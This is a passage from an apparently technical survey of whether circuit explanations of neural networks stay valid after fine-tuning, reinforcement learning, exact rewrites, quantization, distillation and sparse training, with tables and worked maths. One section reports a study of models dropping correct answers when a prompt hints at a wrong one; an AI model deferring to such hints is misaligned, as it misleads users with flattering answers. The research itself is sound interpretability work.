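The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A gender accuracy near 50% means the classifier's answers no longer follow gender.

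| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group's profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is the most favourable result for circuit-guided repair among these studies. The person judging the features never saw a labelled example that separated gender from profession, yet the final classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The retraining also gives encouraging evidence that the repair persists. Gender still helped predict the labels in the retraining data, and the classifier could have recovered it from whatever the ablation had missed, but gender accuracy fell slightly.

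Still, SHIFT ablates features, and Marks and colleagues did not turn it into a weight edit. The ablation subtracts a feature only as much as the autoencoder detects it on a given input. A simple weight edit might instead delete the feature's direction altogether. The autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be at right angles, and deleting one would also disturb others.

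The repair was also rather drastic, removing 82% of the circuit's features. It had to preserve only one behaviour, a choice between two professions, so the experiment provides little evidence about side effects in a general-purpose model. The model was small and the kind of flaw was known, although the method doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance.

### Whether an old circuit explains a fine-tuned model

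Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has explained one of its circuits. Afterward, the same components may do the same jobs, perhaps more strongly. The algorithm may instead stay the same but run in new components, which researchers then have to find. Or the algorithm itself may change, which makes the old explanation wrong.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found mostly the first. They studied a task in which the model reads which objects are in seven labelled boxes and then names the contents of one box. In Llama 7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task, treating all the MLPs as part of the computation. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. They measured faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

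| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. Prakash and colleagues also checked what the heads do. Some appear to pass on the position of the correct box, and others use that position to fetch the object. If so, replacing the position heads' activations with those from a prompt that asks about the third box should make the model name the third object in the original prompt. The heads kept these roles in all three fine-tuned models.

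To explain why arithmetic training improved performance on the box task, the researchers copied activations between models on the same prompt. Giving Llama the outputs of Goat's or FLoat's fetching heads raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned model. So the old explanation identified where the improvement appeared, although the cause may lie partly in components that feed those heads.

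But the explanation was no longer complete. When the researchers repeated the search in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads had the same kinds of roles. This partly matches the second fate, in which the old algorithm spreads into new components. A developer who deleted the original 72 heads from Goat to stop it tracking boxes might find that some of the hundred or so others could still track them. The faithfulness test can't show whether they could, because it switches those heads off.

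### What reinforcement learning changes

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows a circuit through several stages of training. It examines why models abandon correct answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, restoring eight attention heads to their values from the prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, pooled over four kinds of hint. Restoring eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

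These heads appear to predate alignment training. Most of the base models also follow hints when they read plain text, and resetting the most effective attention layer removed about half of the effect in both base and aligned models. To test the weights directly, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into an aligned model. Its tendency to follow hints barely changed, so those weights don't account for the difference between the two models.

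The circuit also carried over to separately trained models. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints, which was enough to make it follow hints in chat format. The eight heads they had found in Meta's instruction-tuned version then reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads.

Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after the final reinforcement learning stage in two public training pipelines, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. Hints had a larger effect after that stage in 12 of 13 tests. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights had hardly changed.

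To find out what had changed, they ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that attend to the hinted option. On new questions with suggested answers, this moved the effect of the hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The control was less clean than planned because some random sets of layers in Tulu moved the effect about as far. Those sets included a layer that holds an important head of the circuit. Twenty more random sets per pipeline, which avoided the circuit's layers, all moved it by less than 30%.

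The old circuit therefore still helps locate the behaviour after reinforcement learning, but it isn't enough to predict how strong the behaviour will be. When the researchers changed only the attention of the heads that read the hint, behaviour in Tulu did not move towards the other checkpoint, and in OLMo it moved less than halfway. A developer who knew only those heads would have missed much of what the training changed.

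Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning also spreads computation more widely. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, estimated the importance of every edge in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, average edge importance was higher, and importance was usually less concentrated in a few edges. In one DeepSeek pair, the average rose by 19% when the researchers estimated it from the opening part of each answer.

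Zhang and colleagues did not see the same pattern in Qwen2.5 after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested that method on only one pair of models, so the difference could be due to the model. They also compared statistics for all the edges and did not check whether any particular circuit survived. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) raises the related concern that a newer study with a similar finding measured importance with every edge active and not through a faithful circuit. If reinforcement learning does add redundant routes, old circuits will tend to become less complete even if their parts keep working.

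### When the old map goes out of date

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) gives a more pessimistic view of circuits found before fine-tuning. It examines the practice of finding a circuit and then fine-tuning only its components. On arithmetic, this worked best with about 3,000 to 3,500 trainable components. But training that many components comes close to fine-tuning the whole model, so the method's success is poor evidence that the original circuit identified the right components.

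*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) tries to use a model's weights before fine-tuning to predict the circuit it will have afterward. It compares the 50 highest-ranked components with those of a fully fine-tuned Mistral 7B on four tasks. The predicted circuits matched the fine-tuned model more closely than circuits from methods that look only at the starting weights. So fine-tuning does change which components are important, though researchers can perhaps partly predict the change.

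Overlap between components doesn't show whether the algorithm changed. In the copying experiments on Pythia, repeated searches of the same unchanged model found quite different sets of edges that performed the same function. The edges found in a fine-tuned model could therefore differ just as much from the original model's even if both models use the same algorithm. According to *Circuit Condensation*, earlier work shows that fine-tuning can preserve a circuit's function even when the heads involved change, but can also make an earlier localization outdated.

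None of these studies identifies an algorithm before fine-tuning and then shows that the model has replaced it with a different one for the same task. Most couldn't have found such a case, because they studied general-purpose training, which put no pressure on the model to replace a method that worked. A fairer test would use a small network. Researchers could train it to answer from the prompt, fine-tune it to answer from a memorized table on inputs where both rules give the same answer, and check whether the old circuit now mispredicts the effects of interventions.

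## Refactored networks and changed architectures

A developer can rewrite a network without changing any of its outputs, for example to make it faster or easier to study. Testing the outputs cannot show whether an old circuit explanation still applies, but for an exact rewrite we can work this out with algebra. After an approximate rewrite, researchers have to test the circuit again, which they have rarely done.

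### Exact rewrites

The simplest rewrite changes the order of the hidden units in an MLP block. As with reordering attention heads, only the units' numbers change.

A unit can also change scale. The activation function ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone, so for any $a>0$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(az)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

On an input of 1, a unit with input weight 2 and output weight 3 has an activation of 2 and contributes 6. If we multiply the input weight by 10 and divide the output weight by 10, the activation becomes 20, but the unit still contributes 6. Setting the unit to 1.5 made it contribute 4.5 before the rescaling, but only 0.45 afterward. The equivalent edit in the rescaled network is to set the unit to 15.

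GPT-2's activation function does not scale this way, but we can make a similar change to its attention heads. A head reads information through one matrix and writes it through another, and the output depends only on the product of the two. We can therefore multiply the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the output.

In some transformers we can also rotate the residual stream. Every component that writes to the stream writes a rotated vector, and every component that reads from it first undoes the rotation. The obstacle is normalization. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, turns a stream vector $x$ into

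$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A rotation mixes the entries, so it usually changes $\mu$ and makes $\gamma$ act on the wrong things. However, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out, we can fold the subtraction of $\mu$ and both learned vectors into neighbouring layers. The only step left is the division by $\sigma$, which now depends only on the vector's length. Rotations preserve length, so after this folding any rotation is allowed.

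The last rewrite duplicates a unit, for example by replacing a unit with output weight 3 with two copies that each have output weight 1.5. Ablating the original unit removes its whole effect, but ablating one copy removes only half. The split can also be uneven. With output weights of 4 and $-1$, ablating the first copy reverses the sign of the combined contribution, and ablating the second increases it by a third.

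Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, simplified one circuit by removing a few apparently redundant components and rescaling others to compensate. They warn that this needs care because components that look redundant may also carry other information.

### Which claims carry over

Reordering, rescaling and rotation are all invertible. Let $R$ be the map from old activations to new ones, $N'$ the rewritten network, and $R(i)$ the translation of intervention $i$. Then

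$$N'_{R(i)}(x)=R\big(N_i(x)\big).$$

If the old alignment gave the map $\tau$, the new one should use $\tau'=\tau\circ R^{-1}$, which converts the activations back before reading them. Since

$$\tau'\big(N'_{R(i)}(x)\big)=\tau\big(N_i(x)\big),$$

an explanation that was counterfactually closed before the rewrite is still closed, with the same tolerance, for the translated interventions. Duplication is different because it creates states in which the two copies disagree, and those states have no counterpart in the old network.

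| Claim about the original network | After an exact rewrite |
|---|---|
| The output depends on which name occurs twice | Still true |
| Giving a whole layer its values from another prompt changes the answer | Still true |
| Head 9.9 copies the name | The head may have a new number |
| Setting the unit to 1.5 contributes 4.5 | The setting has to change with the unit's scale |
| Channel 7 of the residual stream represents gender | A direction across many channels may represent it |
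| Removing this unit destroys the behaviour | May be false after duplication |
| The circuit has 26 heads | The number may change |

Whether a single unit is necessary therefore depends partly on how the network is written, as well as on what it computes. If the original unit was necessary, all its copies together are also necessary. In the example with equal copies, we can also account for changes to one copy by treating the old activation as the average $(h_1+h_2)/2$, so ablating one copy corresponds to halving the old activation. This works because both copies feed the same later components in the same proportions.

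Circuit size is not stable either. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a circuit stays faithful if it gains a variable that contributes nothing to the output.

Exact rewrites also give a reason to prefer mean ablation to zero ablation. Suppose an attention head always writes a constant 0.5 plus a signal that varies with the prompt. We can move the constant into the layer's bias without changing the network's output. Zero-ablating the head removes both the constant and the signal before this rewrite, but only the signal afterward, so the zero-ablation score can change even though the computation hasn't. Mean ablation has the same effect before and after, because the head's average output falls by exactly the amount the bias gained.

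### Removing LayerNorm

LayerNorm makes circuits harder to analyse because the division by $\sigma$ lets every component affect every other component's contribution. Heimersheim (2024) removed it from GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average value in one place at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. Removing every LayerNorm at once damaged the model beyond repair.

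The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals on a filtered collection, where average loss rose from 2.790 to 2.876 for the smallest model and from 2.374 to 2.399 for the largest. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model's average loss jumped from 2.44 to 130, though its median loss hardly changed. The filter had removed texts with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data, such as control characters, and the rewritten model seems to be extremely overconfident on a few of them. An approximate refactoring, like an explanation, therefore needs a declared domain.

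Baroni and colleagues also tested a common shortcut that estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by treating LayerNorm's $\sigma$ as fixed. The estimate was off by 49% on average in the original GPT-2 small and exact in the version without LayerNorm. Normalization can't compensate for an ablated head in that version, so removing a head may do more damage there than in the original.

They also tested a known mechanism, the "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block. These neurons have large weights but push all the logits up or down almost equally, which alone would not change the prediction. They work by changing the factor that normalization uses to scale everything else. The same three neurons stood out in GPT-2 medium before and after LayerNorm was removed. Ablating them raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone weakened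 the effect but didn't eliminate it. A researcher who checked only the neurons' weights would have concluded that the mechanism had survived.

Baroni and colleagues ran activation patching on 480 IOI prompts to check a faster approximation of patching, which was no more accurate without LayerNorm than with it. They did not re-test the full IOI circuit.

### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits, often 4 or 8 instead of 16. Developers usually judge it by accuracy or loss. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that a model can score 75% before and after quantization and still get different questions right.

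*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes mechanistic research on quantized models as preliminary and fragmented. The studies it lists cover separate behaviours, such as refusal and truthfulness, and one found that quantization could bring back knowledge that developers had removed. Rounding might explain this. If quantization rounds weights to multiples of 0.1, an edit that moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.34 disappears, because both values round to 0.3. Quantization could therefore undo an edit even if the circuit explanation of that edit was correct.

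Other work measures internal statistics. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantization hardly changes the number of dead neurons, but this is weak evidence about whether any particular circuit survives. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) is more relevant because one of the hypotheses it tests in nine models is that 4-bit quantization disrupts task circuits. However, it represents a task's circuit by how each head's activation differs from that head's average across tasks, not as a subgraph with a proposed algorithm. No one seems to have directly re-tested a published circuit in a quantized model, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2, though this would take little compute.

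In one set of vision models pruned by deleting weights, circuits had about 2.5 times fewer edges but no fewer active nodes, which suggests that pruning had redistributed the computation instead of simplifying it. The researchers extracted circuits from the pruned models but didn't test whether an explanation from before pruning still held. Comparing edges alone wouldn't answer that question, because Bayat Makou and colleagues got different edges even when they repeated the search on an unchanged model.

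### Distillation

Distillation trains a small student network to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Here researchers have re-tested known circuits. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 small with DistilGPT-2, a student with 6 layers instead of 12, on the IOI and greater-than tasks. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

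| Measure | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IOI accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| IOI logit difference | 2.94 | $-0.47$ |
| Greater-than accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Probability given to valid years | 0.855 | 0.750 |
| Perplexity on simple stories | 11.5 | 17.6 |

On the IOI task, the student scored below chance because it tended to choose the repeated name. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for student heads that had taken over the Name Movers' role. Some had attention patterns similar to the Name Movers', with correlations up to 0.78, but none attended selectively to the correct name. They conclude that the circuit collapsed.

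DistilGPT-2 did lose the circuit, but it lost the behaviour too. It therefore isn't a refactoring of GPT-2 on IOI prompts, or a case where an explanation failed although the function stayed the same. Perplexity rose by 52%, which was a sign of the collapse, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that there was none. But the rise couldn't show which task the student had lost.

The greater-than task is a better test because most of the behaviour survived. In GPT-2, head 9.1 helps to compare the years. Head 4.1 in the student, DistilGPT-2, has very similar attention patterns, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this active remapping into a shallower network. A simpler explanation may be that the student's head began as a copy of the teacher's and kept its function. DistilGPT-2 started training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, its layer 4 sits at about the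 same relative depth as GPT-2's layer 9, and the two heads have the same number within their layers. Either way, the old explanation applies to the student only after someone changes "9.1" to "4.1".

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, searched the same two models for circuits that continue a sequence of numbers scattered through other text. In each model, the circuit alone kept about 80% of the logit difference, and removing it made the difference slightly negative. The student had lost an early head that detects repeated elements. It also relied more heavily on fewer components, and sometimes one component combined several of the teacher's functions. Haskins and Adams saw similar changes in teacher-student pairs of BERT models and of Llama models.

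This is roughly the opposite of duplicating a unit. A component that was one of several contributors in the teacher can become indispensable in the student, so an ablation that was harmless in the large model may be harmful in the small one. Haskins and Adams also report similar patterns of transfer on the IOI task for the same pair of GPT models, which is hard to reconcile with a complete collapse, though the two studies used different methods and may have used different prompts.

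Developers could also try to preserve the mechanism on purpose. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains the student to imitate both the teacher's outputs and components of a chosen circuit in the teacher. It reports that this can transfer the mechanism and that these students outperform students trained on outputs alone. If that holds up, a developer could carry an explanation over to a smaller model instead of rediscovering it.

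### Circuits across training and scale

When two models learn a task separately, no rewrite connects them, so nobody can calculate how to translate a circuit from one to the other. The alternative is to describe what each part of the circuit does and search the other model for a part that does the same thing.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this for the IOI task. They followed Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint they tested, they looked for heads that passed a functional test, such as copying names, and that lowered the logit difference when ablated. They then compared the effect of ablating those heads with that of ablating every head that could have served the same function.

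The heads in the circuit kept changing during training, but the algorithm was much more stable. In Pythia 160M, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Once the circuit had formed, Name Movers and the heads that suppress repeated names together accounted for over 70% of the relevant effect, and the measures for earlier steps were generally above 50%. These measures were also high in the larger models, although their circuits tended to have more components.

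A functional description can therefore survive changes that make a list of heads useless. However, the evidence is limited because IOI is a simple task with few plausible algorithms, and all the Pythia models share an architecture and training data. The 160M circuit also lacked the Duplicate Token Heads found at the other sizes. A share of 50% or 70% leaves room for other routes, which is where any bypasses would be.

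A larger change of architecture can remove the components that an explanation refers to. State-space models such as Mamba carry information forward in a running state and have no attention heads, so the claim "a head attends to the remaining name and copies it" can't be true of them. The more abstract claim, that the model identifies the repeated name and outputs the other one, could still be true. Testing it would require an alignment map from the high-level variables to parts of the running state, and a map that is too flexible can fit even when the model doesn't use those variables. Pythia models are transformers, so results from them don't show whether the claim holds for state-space models.

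### Weight-sparse transformers

The sparse models that Leo Gao cites as progress towards full reverse-engineering have a deliberately changed architecture. Gao and colleagues trained these transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

Sparsity removes most of the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because rotating a sparse network would almost always make many of its zero weights nonzero. The individual channels are therefore no longer an arbitrary choice of axes, which may be part of why single weights are easier to interpret in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that strongly affect the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

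Gao and colleagues used 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything else was fixed at its average. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar overall performance. The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

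The circuit for counting brackets estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation of one network thus correctly predicted the behaviour of others trained separately, although this doesn't show that the dense models make the mistake for the same reason.

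Gao and colleagues linked the two kinds of network more directly by training a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. At each layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back. Training also includes hybrid runs that start in one network and continue in the other, with a loss that penalizes differences from the dense model's output.

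Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change over to the dense model. Altering the channel for quote type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Altering a channel that separates "while True" from "return True" made it more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker. They hand-picked both channels, used 4-layer models, and describe the results as preliminary. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, so nobody is likely to rewrite a leading model this way.

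The small circuits may be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories and again found smaller circuits, then used the same search on a nonsense task. The circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit with only about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

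In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts where the names had opposite genders. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. These circuits apparently chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model, so the search had effectively created a mechanism that the full model didn't use.

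Drori stresses that this is a flaw in the search, not in sparse training. He mostly used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits than the mean ablation in the original study, but in hindsight he thinks mean ablation may have been more faithful. A commenter suggested ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the components outside the circuit instead of all of them at once, because a search can exploit a fixed ablation by choosing components so that the effects of removing the others cancel out.

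Any network built to stand in for another can have a similar problem. Cross-layer transcoders are auxiliary networks that replace a model's MLP blocks with more readable features, each of which can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The output is the same, but a developer who wanted to edit an intermediate step wouldn't find it in the explanation.

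### Testing whether two models share an interpretation

Sun and Toneva ask whether we can tell that two models use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. They call a model an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes the model under some permitted alignment map. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. For approximate equivalence, they measure the worst-case distance between the two sets of implementations.

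The definition has the same problem that Sutter and colleagues found with unrestricted alignment maps, so Sun and Toneva also measure how spread out an interpretation's implementations are. If the implementations are very spread out, similarity between two models is weak evidence that their interpretations match.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the practical test, which they call congruity, uses samples.

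1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm.
2. Compare internal activations by checking how well a linear map can convert one model's activations into the other's.
3. For each model, check whether a variant is at least as close to another variant of the same model as it is to a variant of the other model.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and count the number $s$ of comparisons in which it is.

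The score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Each round has two comparisons, one for each model. If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its own model's variants than to the other's only about half the time, so $s/n$ and the score are both about 1. If they don't, it should nearly always be closer to its own model's variants, so $s/n$ is about 2 and the score is about 0.

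Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers from each. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of transformers built from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs from different sorting programs and 0.01 for pairs from a sorting and a counting program, so the test also detected partial similarity.

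They then applied it to the IOI task in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, and either difference could make their activations less alike. A more convincing test would compare models from one family that solve the task in different ways.

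Congruity has some of the invariance that refactoring requires. It allows any linear conversion between activations, so it treats reordered, rescaled, rotated and duplicated units as the same representation. It is less suitable when a rewrite stores a variable in a different, non-linear form.

The test's more serious limitation is that it compares activations, not the effects of interventions. In the earlier network, either of two identical units can turn the output on. Suppose a second network connects only the first unit to the output. The units' activations are the same in both networks on every ordinary input, but setting the first unit to 0 turns the output off only in the second. The test also relies on having the right circuit for each model, since changing a component wrongly judged unimportant could alter the mechanism.

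So a high score suggests that an old explanation may still apply, but a developer also needs to know how to translate each intervention and whether the translation has the same effect. The bridges between sparse and dense models come closer to providing this because researchers use them to carry an intervention from one model to the other and measure its effect. Exact rewrites would be a good way to calibrate such methods. Researchers could rotate GPT-2's residual stream, split some of its heads into unequal copies, and check whether a method recovers the translation they already know.

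## Proving circuit claims on a bounded domain

Most tests of language-model circuits use a sample of prompts and interventions, so they can't rule out failures on untested cases. A solver can rule them out if the claim covers a limited domain and the network's arithmetic is simple enough. Hadad and colleagues proved such claims for small vision networks. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani tried to do the same for transformers but succeeded at GPT-2 scale only after rebuilding part of the model.

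### How a solver proves a claim

Somani uses solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which take a list of constraints and look for values that satisfy all of them. The researcher writes the circuit's arithmetic as constraints, limits the input to the declared domain $D$, and adds the negation of the claim. If $d(C,x)$ is the answer of circuit $C$ on input $x$, and $P$ is a short program that is supposed to describe the circuit, the solver looks for

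$$x\in D\quad\text{such that}\quad d(C,x)\neq P(x).$$

If the solver shows that the constraints are unsatisfiable, the claim holds on the whole domain. If it finds an input $x$ that satisfies them, $x$ is a counterexample. The solver may also return "unknown".

One claim about the network with two hidden units that copy the same input is that setting $h_1$ to 0 always turns the output off. To test this, the solver looks for an $x$ with $h_1=0$, $h_2=x$ and $h_1+h_2\ge 1$. It returns $x=1$, which disproves the claim because $h_2$ keeps the output on. If the claim is instead that setting both units to 0 always turns the output off, the last constraint becomes $0+0\ge 1$. No input satisfies that, so the claim is proved.

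Solvers handle linear and piecewise-linear functions well, but transformers contain harder operations. Attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the input, and LayerNorm involves a square root and a division. Somani therefore trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with a piecewise-linear activation function and with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear replacement for the attention softmax. He then removed LayerNorm by fine-tuning, which raised the loss by only 0.0087, but the multiplication inside attention remained.

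### Four properties and a certified radius

Somani's circuits keep some of the network's connections (edges) and set the contributions of the rest to zero. A circuit's answer is whichever of a few candidate tokens has the highest logit. In the task of closing a quotation, the only candidates are a single and a double quotation mark. He tries to prove four properties.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
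| Equivalence | $d(C,x)=P(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$ |
| Invariance | Any two inputs in $D$ that differ only in ways declared irrelevant get the same answer |
| Edge necessity | For every edge in the circuit, cutting it changes the answer on at least one input in $D$ |
| Robustness | For every $x$ in $D$, changing each entry of the final residual stream by at most $\varepsilon$ never changes the answer |

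Robustness covers infinitely many changes, but without a final LayerNorm it reduces to a simple formula. The logit of token $t$ is $u_t\cdot r+b_t$, where $r$ is the final residual stream and $u_t$ is the token's output vector. Suppose the circuit answers $y$, with a margin $m$ over the other candidate $t$. Adding $\eta$ to the stream changes the margin by $(u_y-u_t)\cdot\eta$. The worst case is when every entry of $\eta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the opposite sign to the matching entry of $u_y-u_t$. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u_y-u_t$, which is the L1 distance between the two output vectors. The answer is therefore safe as long as $\varepsilon$ is below

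$$\rho=\frac{m}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}.$$

If the stream has two entries, with $u_y-u_t=(2,-1)$ and a margin of 0.6, the certified radius is $0.6/3=0.2$. The change $(-0.2,\,0.2)$ lowers the margin by $0.4+0.2=0.6$ and produces a tie, while any change that moves each entry by less than 0.2 leaves the answer unchanged. With more than two candidates, the radius is the smallest of these ratios across the competitors to $y$.

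Somani first proved all four properties for a model with about 8,000 parameters. Its quotation circuit had three edges, and its circuit for choosing a square or curly closing bracket had six. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, and Somani acknowledges that running them all would have settled equivalence without a solver.

That model still contained a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm. When Somani retrained it, the robustness check returned "unknown" because half of the inputs lay too close to a boundary between the substitute's linear pieces. He found no input on which the answer changed. A version without normalization passed the check.

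### Searching for an exact circuit

At the scale of GPT-2, Somani began by searching for existing circuits. He selected a circuit on one set of prompts and tested it once on fresh ones, which then joined the search set for the next round. (An earlier pilot had looked perfect, but its 128 prompts turned out to be 16 prompts repeated eight times.)

| Round | Prompts used in the search | Correct on fresh prompts: quotations | Correct on fresh prompts: brackets |
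|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| B | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| C | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

A score of 255 out of 256 is excellent by the usual standards of circuit research, but a single failure refutes a claim about every prompt. The quotation circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt. The bracket circuit became exact in round C, but only by growing to 340 edges and keeping all 144 attention heads, so it localizes almost nothing.

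Both tasks need the same algorithm, which is to find the opening mark and output its partner. Somani concludes that the difference comes from how the model distributes the two behaviours, not from the difficulty of the tasks.

Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats circuit discovery as a family of computational problems. One is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input. The paper distinguishes local circuits, which must match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which must match it on every possible input.

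Many versions of these problems are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Some are harder still. Many stay intractable even when researchers limit features such as the network's depth, or accept approximate answers. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that local and global problems can differ in complexity, which they think helps explain why circuits that look faithful on the tested inputs can fail on others.

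Their results cover multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network inside a transformer's MLP blocks. They concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. Some weaker problems are also tractable, including finding a quasi-minimal circuit, though such a circuit may contain many unnecessary components. The results are still a reason not to expect one search method to find the smallest exact circuit in any network. A researcher can avoid the worst case by changing the network, as Somani did next.

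### Building a circuit and finding the bypass

Somani replaced the attention patterns of two heads in the quotation circuit, 7.11 and 9.0, with short programs. Each program computes where its head attends from the tokens and their positions alone. For example, a program might select the latest quotation mark. Using these programs removes the multiplication of queries by keys, and the rest of each head's arithmetic is linear for any given prompt.

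Installing the programs caused some mistakes, so Somani retrained the whole model to correct them. He had already found that ordinary retraining of the 8,000-parameter model restored the right answers by teaching it to bypass the programs. When he added a training penalty to make each program matter, the mechanism moved to a later head. The programs carried the behaviour only after he also penalized joint bypasses and replaced the later head.

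At the scale of GPT-2, even the penalties failed. Two attempts of 10,000 steps didn't restore every answer. A longer attempt did, but the model no longer depended on the two installed programs. They appeared to work, yet removing both changed none of the model's answers.

The bypass existed before retraining. When Somani removed heads 7.11 and 9.0 from the model as it was before he installed anything, it still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly (98.1%). Retraining only extended the bypass to the last 24 prompts. When he removed the entire circuit selected at that stage, the model got 710 right, not far above the 640 it would get by always giving the same answer. The bypass therefore avoids the two heads but seems to rely on other parts of that circuit.

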